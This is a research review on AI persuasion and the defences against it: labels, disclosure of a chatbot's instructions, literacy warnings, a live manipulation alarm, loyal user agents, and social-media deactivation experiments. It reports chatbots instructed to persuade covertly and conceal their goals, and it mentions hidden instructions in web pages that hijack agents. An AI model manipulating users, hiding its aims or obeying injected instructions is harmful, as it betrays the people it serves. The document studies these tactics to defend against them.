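*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message from GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

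The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0. Of the people who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The AI label also didn't make people less willing to share the message. However, older participants responded about 3 points less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

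The word "expert" may have given the AI some authority, and the experiment dates from 2024, when people knew less about AI. Earlier results were also mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But people can rate a message poorly and still be persuaded by it. Stronger counter-evidence comes from a study of 554 people described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. Talking to a language model reduced their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more if they thought they were talking to a human.

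### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

A plain label did no better in live conversation. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on which AI had proved persuasive before (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Only the notices around the chatbot differed between participants.

| Notice | Shift toward the chatbot's position |
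|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label gave people little new information. At least 98 percent realized they were talking to an AI even without it, and 29.5 percent of the unlabeled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal. People who saw this notice argued back more, and they wrote slightly more messages than the unlabeled group. Everyone had to complete two exchanges, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people would have left after reading the notice. The protection might therefore be greater in practice, though it might also weaken as people get used to such notices. The experiment doesn't show which part of the notice mattered, and the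 order to conceal the goal may have put people off more than the goal itself.

Residents can't use this defense on their own, because only the campaign knows what instructions it gave its chatbot. A dishonest campaign could also publish false instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Promoted products in shopping conversations

Disclosure worked less well when the chatbot was selling something. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one from a large catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

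| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

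The last column is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the standard errors, the true reduction could be about 12 points, but even that would remove less than a third of the chatbot's increase over the 20 percent baseline.

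Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still picked sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance. A seller must therefore choose between more sales and less risk of discovery. Shoppers do badly in both cases because most of them don't notice the promotion.

Participants could exchange their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. It fell by the same amount among people who had seen the labels all along, so they may not have understood what the labels meant.

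Disclosure had more effect in the political experiment, possibly because people who already have an opinion on a policy want to defend it, whereas someone looking for a novel may welcome any suggestion. The sponsored books were also no worse on average than the others, so participants had little reason to resist the recommendations. A real seller might promote whatever earns it the most, and following its advice could leave shoppers worse off.

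### Warnings that don't need the persuader's cooperation

Anyone can give a general warning, including a school, a newspaper or a friend. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a one-paragraph warning. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present one side of an issue, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate."

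In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the shift in opinion by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60), or 2.1 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.7 to 3.4).

Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. Their opinions shifted 3.5 points less than the control group's, compared with 3.2 points less for people who got only the general warning. A reason to suspect a motive may therefore be enough, even if people haven't seen the chatbot's instructions.

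Orchinik and Rand measured opinions right after the conversation and didn't contact participants again. A resident who read the paragraph in September might have forgotten it by the referendum. Nobody knows whether the paragraph would still work by the tenth conversation.

### When a warning blocks good information

A warning that makes people resist false arguments may make them resist true ones too. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. But their chatbots argued about disputed political questions, so the experiments can't show whether warned people would also reject a sound correction.

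DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this more directly. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception each participant held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the view most academic economists hold and was instructed not to deceive.

Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Others read a stronger warning that also described the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. The lighter warning reduced the correction by 23 percent and the stronger one by 28 percent. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34 percent of the control group abandoned it,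 compared with 22 percent of those who saw the stronger warning.

People who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. They also trusted AI less afterwards and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. The researchers used only true statements and real photographs, so a politician could do the same, without lying, to stop supporters from hearing corrections.

A fourth group read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts and are best treated as helpful tools. Both partisan warnings weakened the correction significantly more than this message did. Perhaps people discount a source more when it may be working against them than when it just makes mistakes. That would fit with Orchinik and Rand's warning, which raised the possibility of a motive and also worked, although the two studies differed in other ways.

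### Inoculation and live alarms

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) compared inoculation before a chatbot conversation with a live alarm during it. The 150 US participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used ten manipulative turns, such as flattering the user or describing one hotel much more warmly than another.

The alarm was a separate AI model that checked each exchange for five kinds of manipulation. When it detected one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and displayed a question for the user to think about.

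| Defense | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Live alarm that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alarm that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alarm that users could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. Half of the control group chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of people with this alarm. Requiring a reply didn't help, perhaps because people resented the interruption or just typed something to get past it.

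The trial tested inoculation with the two briefings, and their reductions of about 12 percentage points narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 30 people in each group, this is weak evidence that inoculation fails against AI. The trial also covered only a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, so it doesn't show how long a briefing's effects would last.

Users had a button for flagging manipulative messages, but 80 percent never flagged one, and none of the defenses significantly changed that share. The alarm seems to have made people more careful without making them better at spotting manipulation, so they might lose its protection when they switch it off.

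The system also gave false alarms. Among people who could dismiss it, it missed about 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and raised about 4.1 alarms on the 18 ordinary turns, so nearly a third of its alarms were wrong according to the script. Security researchers have found that people start to ignore warnings they see repeatedly, and false alarms probably speed this up.

Older research on inoculation is somewhat encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which training helped people recognize emotional manipulation, but helped them tell truth from falsehood only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts, headlines and videos, which can't reply.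 *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes exposing people to AI failures directly instead of only describing them, but doesn't test the idea.

### AI assistants that work for the user

Alex Pentland, a computational social scientist at MIT and Stanford, wants everyone to have an AI agent that acts only in its owner's interest. In *AI's missing ingredient*, he worries that AI's ability to tell stories gives it power over what people believe and do. The agent he proposes would run on a phone or laptop and use its owner's data without sharing it. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025), a report on one of his talks, it would compare products by their specifications, price and other buyers' experiences, so its owner wouldn't need to see the advertising.

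For the referendum, a similar agent could read a campaign's text messages, remove the emotional appeals, check the figures and add the other side's best arguments. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law article, describes hypothetical agents that would also question and contest decisions made by the AI systems of companies and other institutions.

There is little evidence so far that such agents work. Pentland expected the first field tests, with volunteer Consumer Reports subscribers, in early 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *Loyal Agents*, describes plans for a neutral rating service that would test agents' loyalty in simulated settings. AI Watchdog is closer to a real test, but it only raises alarms, whereas Pentland's agent would decide what its owner sees.

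Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents fell for manipulative web designs. Genasci Smith, Wu and King point out in *Designing Loyalty* (2026) that attackers can also hide instructions in a page that an agent reads. Pentland expects agents to be immune to emotional manipulation, and a smiling face in an advertisement may have no effect on them. But if many voters used agents, campaigns would have a reason to write for the agents instead of the voters.

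The more basic problem is that a company usually supplies the agent. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) describes how Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft hope to build the leading agents or to steer the companies that do. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite Alexa for Shopping, which recommends products without telling users how it weighs Amazon's own against others. The bookshop experiment shows how strong a shopping assistant's influence can be, since its chatbot led most users to a sponsored book. Schneier on Security's *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025) warns that assistants already push people to act against their own interests.

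An honest supplier only partly solves this, because an agent that rebuts arguments also persuades. Someone has to decide which messages to rebut and what counts as the other side. If most of the town used the same agent, a slight bias in those decisions would push thousands of voters in the same direction, and they would be less suspicious of the agent than of a campaign.

In Stanford HAI's interview *Sandy Pentland* (2025), Pentland proposes a legal duty of loyalty like the one a doctor owes a patient, which he thinks existing law can provide. He also calls for public records of what AI systems do and for sellers to pay for the harm they cause. Genasci Smith and colleagues want a duty of loyalty too, but think it needs action by Congress, regulators and technical standards bodies. They argue that disclosure isn't enough because users can't see the options an agent rejected. Liability would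 probably work better for purchases than for politics, because a customer who overpaid for a hotel can show what she lost, while a voter whose agent gave her a slanted summary can't easily put a price on it.

Users could avoid depending on a company by running an open model on their own computers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an open model for their alarm with this in mind, although their prototype ran on the researchers' server. For now, running a model at home takes more technical skill than most people have and more effort than they can spare.

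### Who uses a defense, and who else benefits

Researchers decide who gets a warning in an experiment, but in ordinary life people have to look for one, and those who most need it may be the least likely to do so. In the AI Watchdog trial, people with more trust in AI followed more of the manipulative suggestions and reported less manipulation. The researchers measured trust only after the conversation, which may have influenced it. Still, people who see no manipulation have little reason to install a warning tool. Public campaigns can reach some of these people. One field experiment showed 90-second inoculation videos in YouTube's advertising slots to about 5.4 million users.

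Whether a warning changes the result of the water referendum depends on how many chatbot users read it and how much support the sale already had. Suppose 4,800 residents would support the sale without AI and chatbots would persuade another 300 of the 6,000 users, so that it passes with 5,100 votes. If every user reads a warning that halves the number persuaded, only 150 switch and the sale fails with 4,950. If only 2,000 users read it, 250 switch and the sale passes with 5,050. If 4,900 residents had supported the sale without AI, it would pass even if every user read the warning.

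A voter who never uses a chatbot benefits when a warning stops a neighbor from switching to a position that is bad for the town. But she is also harmed if a warning makes her neighbors ignore a correction that would have led to a better vote.

It is less clear whether a defense limits what people pass on, because these trials measured what participants believed or chose, and none followed what they later told friends and relatives. Even if everyone received it, a warning that works half the time would stop only the less contagious rumors. The voter's brother-in-law may have read a warning before he opened the chat, but he can still repeat the figure to her at dinner without mentioning the warning.

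## Experiments in which individuals leave social media

Labels, warnings and alarms are for people who keep talking to chatbots. A more drastic step is to leave altogether. Much of the evidence on leaving comes from social media experiments, in which researchers have offered thousands of people money to close their accounts for a few weeks.

These studies are relevant to AI persuasion partly because AI writes a growing share of posts, so leaving social media is a way to avoid that persuasion. Most platforms also use an algorithm to choose what each user sees. If those choices shape people's politics, people who quit should start to differ politically from people who stay.

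The comparison is weak in one important respect, because a campaign's chatbot argues one side to everybody, while a feed may show posts for and against the sale of the water company, whose effects could cancel out. Leaving also has different effects. A person who quits Facebook stops seeing what her friends post there, so she escapes some of the influence they would have passed on, but if she gives up a chatbot, she still hears from her brother-in-law, who may repeat its arguments.

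### Facebook before the 2018 midterms

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 US Facebook users in October 2018 how much money they would need to stay off the platform for four weeks, until just after the midterm elections. When the answers were weighted to match US Facebook users, the median was $100, or about $25 a week, and the mean was $180.

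The main analysis covered 1,661 people who were willing to leave for less than $102. The researchers paid 580 of them, chosen at random, $102 to leave, while the other 1,081 carried on as usual. In spot checks, the leavers' accounts were closed 90 percent of the time.

Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People watched more television alone and spent more time with friends and family, but they didn't replace the news they had been getting on Facebook. They spent 15 percent less time on news and did slightly worse on a ten-question news quiz, scoring 0.14 points below the control group's average of 7.26. They were also a little happier (by 0.09 standard deviations). Leaving had no detectable effect on voter turnout.

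Leaving social media lowered an index of political polarization by 0.16 standard deviations, mainly because Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy and saw less news that favored their own side. For comparison, a different index of polarization rose by 0.38 standard deviations between 1996 and 2018. Feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

Many people also found leaving easier than they had expected. After four weeks away, the payment they wanted for staying away another four weeks dropped by up to 14 percent, and about 80 percent said that leaving was good for them. Several weeks after the experiment, they were using the Facebook app 22 percent less than the control group, and 5 percent still had their accounts closed after nine weeks.

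### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

Two of the same researchers then led a much larger study with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta paid the costs but could not block publication. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the results show the effect of five additional weeks away. During those five weeks, the larger offer cut the share of people using the platform on a given day by about 83 percent.

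| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 standard deviations | −0.090 standard deviations |
| Political knowledge (overall) | −0.033, not significant | Not significant |
| Hostility between parties | −0.031, not significant | −0.030, not significant |
| Division on issues | Not significant, at most 0.04 either way | Not significant, at most 0.04 either way |
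| Belief that the election was legitimate | Not significant, at most 0.04 either way | Not significant, at most 0.04 either way |
| Turnout | Not significant, at most about 1.6 percentage points either way | Not significant, at most about 1.6 percentage points either way |

Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Some of this drop is almost automatic, since a person without a Facebook account can't post about politics there.

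The small change in overall knowledge combines two opposite changes. People who left Facebook knew less about recent events, by 0.098 standard deviations. For example, fewer of them knew that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. But they were slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, by 0.042 standard deviations, and less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. This improvement is the closest the study comes to showing that leaving protects people from false persuasion, but it was not statistically significant after adjusting for the large number of outcomes.

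The estimated effect on votes is the most relevant to the water referendum. Leaving Facebook shifted the two-party vote in the sample away from Donald Trump by 1.16 percentage points. This estimate also fell just short of the study's threshold, and the researchers warn that the effect on opinions of Trump was smaller than a vote shift of this size would imply. If the effect is real, it is large enough to decide a close vote.

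One reason for the small effects may be that people who leave a platform still get nearly as much political information. Participants who stayed reported getting it 26 times a week across all sources, and those who left reported about 25, a drop of around 4 percent. Those who left also moved some of their time to similar apps. People who left Facebook spent about two more minutes a day on Instagram and eight more on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter. People who left Instagram also spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps, equal to half the time the control group spent on Instagram.

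Leaving social media did improve people's moods a little. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same two experiments, an index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.060 standard deviations when people deactivated Facebook and by 0.041 when they deactivated Instagram.

All these results come from people who agreed to leave for the money offered. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million users to get 19,857 participants. The study can't show how leaving would affect someone who would refuse $150.

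### France, Bosnia and WhatsApp

Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, ran a similar trial with 2,246 Facebook users during the French presidential election of April 2022. They offered 1,117 users €80 to stay off Facebook until the day after the second round, a little over three weeks. As in the United States, leaving made people slightly happier and less informed about the news. It had no overall effect on polarization between parties or between social groups.

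About half of those assigned to leave also received four messages with advice on addictive use, privacy, misinformation and civility. The advice did little to help them stay informed, so learning to use better news sources seems to be a separate problem from quitting one.

Compliance was a weakness of the French trial. Only 35 to 38 percent of those assigned to leave said they hadn't checked Facebook at all, although the survey company monitored their accounts and some people may have misread the question. The results are intention-to-treat effects, so leaving completely could have a larger effect.

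In Bosnia and Herzegovina, leaving Facebook worsened ethnic attitudes, the opposite of the hoped-for effect. Asimovic and colleagues studied 556 Facebook users in July 2019, in the week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed 8,372 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. They paid a randomly chosen group to leave the platform. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, those who left were happier than those who stayed, but less informed and more negative toward the other ethnic group. Asimovic and colleagues suspect that people who stayed saw expressions of regret from members of other groups, while people who left talked mostly with their own group about what the other groups had done.

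If that explanation is right, the effect of opting out depends on what people use instead of the platform. Someone in the water town who quits a platform may rely more on relatives, and if those relatives have been talking to a persuasive chatbot, she could hear more of its arguments than before.

WhatsApp is a useful test of content that spreads from person to person, because it has no algorithmic feed and messages travel through private chats and groups. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports coordinated trials in Brazil, India and South Africa during the four weeks before each country's elections. Researchers paid participants either to avoid photos, videos and other multimedia on WhatsApp or to limit their use of the app to ten minutes a day. Both groups saw less misinformation and less uncivil political discussion, but they also kept up less with political news. Their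 political attitudes didn't shift. Their well-being improved, particularly if they spent more of their time offline.

Cutting back without leaving is also hard to sustain. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments, with more than 870 participants, in which researchers asked young adults to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The great majority went over their limits, and their mental health did not improve. The US trials got much better compliance by closing accounts completely and making payment depend on it, but an ordinary person can't count on either.

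A larger international study is under way but has not yet reported results. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to cut their use for two weeks, with data collected throughout 2026. The main outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes between groups and well-being, so the study may show whether Bosnia was an exception.

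### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All of these trials start with people who already use a platform, most of whom have used it for years. If the platform changed their views early on, a few weeks away may not change them back. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, provides some evidence of this.

X lets users choose between a feed arranged by its algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stick with it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the 4,965 who finished, 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24 percent the chronological one, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

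| Outcome (change in percentage points) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizing issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

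Every change in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on current issues to the right, and switching it off did not move them back. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt toward the other party.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed users about 20 percent more conservative posts, 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations. People newly introduced to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who turned the algorithm off at that point would still have received those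 posts.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had used it for a long time, while those who switched it on had previously chosen to avoid it and were slightly older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast between the two groups, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that differences they couldn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control, may explain part of it. The direction of the shift is specific to X in 2023.

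If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the mechanism, opting out late helps less than opting out early. Suppose a feed has recommended accounts that favor the water sale to a resident for six months, and he follows a dozen of them. If he switches off recommendations, he will still see posts from those accounts. To get back to where he started, he would also have to unfollow them, which he may not want to do because he now likes them. Leaving the platform would cut off those posts too. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is why the trials in which people left Facebook had some political effects, while those that only changed the feed did not.

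The same may apply to chatbots if they lead people to other sources of influence. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of a conversation's effect had worn off about ten months later, but the experiments included nothing designed to renew it. If a campaign chatbot persuaded someone to join a mailing list or a neighborhood group, the list or group would remain a source of influence after she stopped using the chatbot. She would then need to opt out of that too, and she might think of joining as her own choice rather than as part of the chatbot's influence.

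### One person leaving and everyone leaving

Each trial compares people who leave social media with people who stay, in a country where almost everyone else stays. In 2020, about 5,400 people were assigned to leave Facebook for the full six weeks. They were roughly one in 32,000 US users, based on the 172 million that Allcott and colleagues had reported two years earlier. The leavers' friends, newspapers and political parties carried on as before.

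Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares this to one smoker quitting in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers. The quitter's health improves less than it would if everybody quit, because she still breathes their smoke. Felton defines the two effects formally. In simplified notation, let Y(you, others) be a person's outcome, given what she does and what everyone else does:

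Effect of one person leaving = Y(leave, stay) − Y(stay, stay)

Effect of everyone leaving = Y(leave, leave) − Y(stay, stay)

Suppose a resident's support for the water sale would be 40 out of 100 if the platform didn't exist. Her own exposure adds 2 points, and other people's exposure adds 3 through what they tell her.

| | Everyone else stays | Everyone else leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **She stays** | 45 | 42 |
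| **She leaves** | 43 | 40 |

A trial measures the difference between the two cells on the left, which is 2 points. Removing the platform for everyone would take her from 45 to 40, a change of 5 points. The other 3 points affect the people who leave and the people who stay equally, so they cancel out when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. A larger trial would measure the 2 points more precisely but would still miss the other 3.

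A trial can also overstate the effect of removing the platform for everyone. If other people's use lowered her support by 1 point, perhaps because they read corrections and passed them on, the trial would still measure an effect of 2 points, but removing the platform for everyone would change her support by only 1 point.

Felton describes several ways other people's social media use can affect someone who has left. Friends may show her posts on their phones. The platform may affect their moods, which may then affect hers. If they arrange their social lives online, she may feel left out, which would not happen if they all left together. News organizations may also publish more negative stories because these spread well on social media, and she reads them in the newspaper. That last effect would be hard to detect even in a trial that removed a whole school or town from the platform, because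 the newspapers would still be writing for everybody else.

The researchers who ran the US trials said much of this. Allcott and colleagues wrote that their estimates from the 2018 study were most relevant to individuals making their own decisions about Facebook. In the 2020 study, Allcott and colleagues cautioned that if many users left at once, or a platform disappeared, there might be "broader 'general equilibrium' effects" on where people find information and what the media report. These effects, which follow when many people act at once, account for the other 3 points in the example.

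### Two readings of the small effects

The simplest reading of these results is that the platforms have little influence on politics. The 2020 estimates are small and precise, and the French and WhatsApp trials also support this reading. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* supports it too. For three months around the 2020 election, this experiment showed some of its 23,377 US Facebook users less content from sources that shared their politics. The change did not make them less hostile to the other party or less extreme.

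A second reading is that the platforms matter in ways that one person can't undo by leaving. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue that trials of this kind will usually underestimate effects on society. If researchers paid long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week, they give as an example, the users would still speak the language about as well as before, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Likewise, by the fall of 2020 most voters had held an opinion of Trump for years, and a few weeks without Facebook was unlikely to erase whatever Facebook had contributed to it. Influence also spreads between users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment on turnout in which more of the extra votes came through users' friends than from the users themselves.

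These arguments show that a null result doesn't prove the platforms harmless, but they are not evidence of harm. One weakness is that if using Facebook doesn't change anyone's views, users have nothing to pass on to their friends, so the 3 points in the example can't come from conversation. Those points would have to come from lasting effects of earlier exposure or from changes in how newspapers and campaigns behave.

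They could also come from direct effects too small for a trial to establish. Leaving Facebook had an estimated effect of 0.031 standard deviations on hostility between parties. Allcott and colleagues cite research that found this hostility grew by 0.021 standard deviations a year from 1978, so the estimate equals about a year and a half of the trend. If other people's exposure made the total effect five times as large, it would equal more than seven years of the trend. Five is close to the highest multiplier in the example based on the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues. Nobody has measured such a multiplier for Facebook, so this shows only that a tiny individual effect is compatible with a sizable collective one.

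Polarization is also the wrong measure of a persuader who wants to move everyone in the same direction. If a chatbot makes supporters and opponents of the water sale 5 points more favorable, the distance between them stays the same, so a measure of polarization would miss the effect. Something similar may have happened in 2020. Leaving Facebook made strong Democrats more partisan on the issues and seemed to make strong Republicans less so, which Allcott and colleagues say could mean that both groups moved toward Democratic positions. On X, too, opinions shifted but hostility between the parties didn't. Results on votes and specific opinions are therefore a better guide to AI persuasion than results on polarization, and they are less reassuring.

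The evidence doesn't show which interpretation is right, though I think the X results make it hard to maintain that platforms have no political influence. The difference matters little to a person deciding alone whether to leave. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that these trials can inform an individual's decision to take a break, because everyone else would stay on the platform, as they did in the trials. On that evidence, she can expect to feel slightly better, know a little less about the news and hold nearly the same political opinions. The interpretations differ on what a collective remedy could achieve. Removing the platforms for everybody would change little if they have little influence, but it could change a lot if most of their influence comes through other people. Only studies in which whole groups leave together can measure how much.

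## Experiments on spillovers and on leaving in groups

People who keep using a platform or chatbot can affect someone who has left it. They can pass on what they heard there or leave her out, for instance by planning parties in an app she no longer has. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly in settings without AI, and have recently begun to study whole groups that cut back together.

### Hearing it from someone else

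*No Need to Watch* (Druckman, Levendusky and McLain, 2018) tested whether persuasion spreads through conversation to people who missed the original message. Some participants watched partisan news and then discussed it with participants who had not. The discussions changed the opinions of people who hadn't watched, and the effect depended on whether a group contained only fellow partisans or a mix of Democrats and Republicans.

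The voter in the water town is in a similar position when her brother-in-law comes to dinner, except that he may never mention the water company, whereas the researchers made sure their participants talked about the news. Even the hidden persuader in the eight-week experiment, which was instructed to raise its subject, seldom found a chance to do so.

People can also pass on a habit without passing on an opinion. In field experiments David Nickerson published in 2008, canvassers visited homes with two registered voters and urged whoever answered the door to vote or, in the comparison homes, to recycle. The comparison was fair because someone had answered the door in both groups. In the homes where canvassers urged voting, the other registered voter also became more likely to vote.

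AI might spread participation in the same way. In the petition experiments, AI gained most of its extra signatures from people who already agreed with the cause. If the same is true of voting, a campaign chatbot that gets the brother-in-law to the polls may also lead his wife to vote. But people who share a home probably influence each other more than most acquaintances do, so Nickerson's result is likely to be near the upper end of spillover effects.

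Arguments lose detail when people repeat them. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) ran a telephone-game experiment that tracked information from official reports to news articles to messages that participants wrote about the articles. In a second experiment, a nationally representative sample read either an article or one of those messages. People who read a message learned significantly less, unless its writer was knowledgeable and shared their politics. In that case, they learned the same facts as they would have from the article but evaluated them differently.

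This should limit how far AI persuasion spreads, since the brother-in-law will repeat few of the AI's many claims. But if he shares the voter's politics and has just spent fifteen minutes on the subject, he may be close to Carlson's ideal informant. Unlike the AI, he also knows the voter. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and they caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience trusts. It is unclear whether the lost detail or the added trust matters more.

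No published experiment seems to follow an AI's argument from the person who heard it to someone who didn't. The closest is *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), in which each human participant joined a text chat with two AI agents. One agent argued for a position, and the other played a fellow listener. Participants changed their attitudes more when the fellow listener appeared to be persuaded, and most of all if they had already chatted with it in an icebreaker session. They changed less when it remained unpersuaded.

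Sasaki's result suggests that a companion's reaction affects how persuasive an argument is, though it isn't a spillover, because the participants heard the persuader themselves. A neighbor who announces that a chatbot convinced him may make others easier to persuade, and a campaign could fake such a neighbor.

Nickerson's method would work for AI. Researchers could recruit households in which one person uses a chatbot and another doesn't, give half of the users a persuasive conversation and the other half a neutral one, and survey the non-users a week later. The difficulty is the number of households. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

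16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 10-point shift among users takes about 100 households per group. If a tenth of that shift reaches non-users, detecting their 1-point shift takes about 10,000 households per group.

An effect of that size would matter little to the result of the water referendum. In the original example, chatbots win over 300 of 6,000 users, or 5 percent, and the sale passes by 5,200 votes to 4,800. If influence on the 4,000 non-users is a fifth as strong, another 40 people switch and the sale passes by 5,240 to 4,760. Most of the harm to the voter still comes from the votes of people who talked to the chatbot directly. Second-hand influence matters more for her own beliefs, or when the vote is very close.

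### The price of being the only one to leave

Other people's use can harm someone without changing her mind. In 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,000 US college students to estimate this harm in dollars. Their results appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

Researchers told the students to expect a study that would pay people to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Each student chose between staying and leaving at a series of payment levels, which showed the lowest payment they would accept. A computer then drew an offer at random. Researchers could invite students whose minimum was below the offer to leave for the full amount offered, so students had nothing to gain by exaggerating their minimum.

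The researchers first asked students about leaving while everyone else stayed. Next, they asked them to imagine that the researchers had offered all participating students at their university money to leave as well. Finally, they asked what it would be worth to students to have all participants at their university leave, including themselves. One randomly chosen student would make this decision for the whole university, and the researchers would pay the others just enough to compensate them.

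| Situation, for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| Leaving when fellow students have offers to leave too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

(A 2023 draft gave $59 and $28 for TikTok in place of $55 and $24.)

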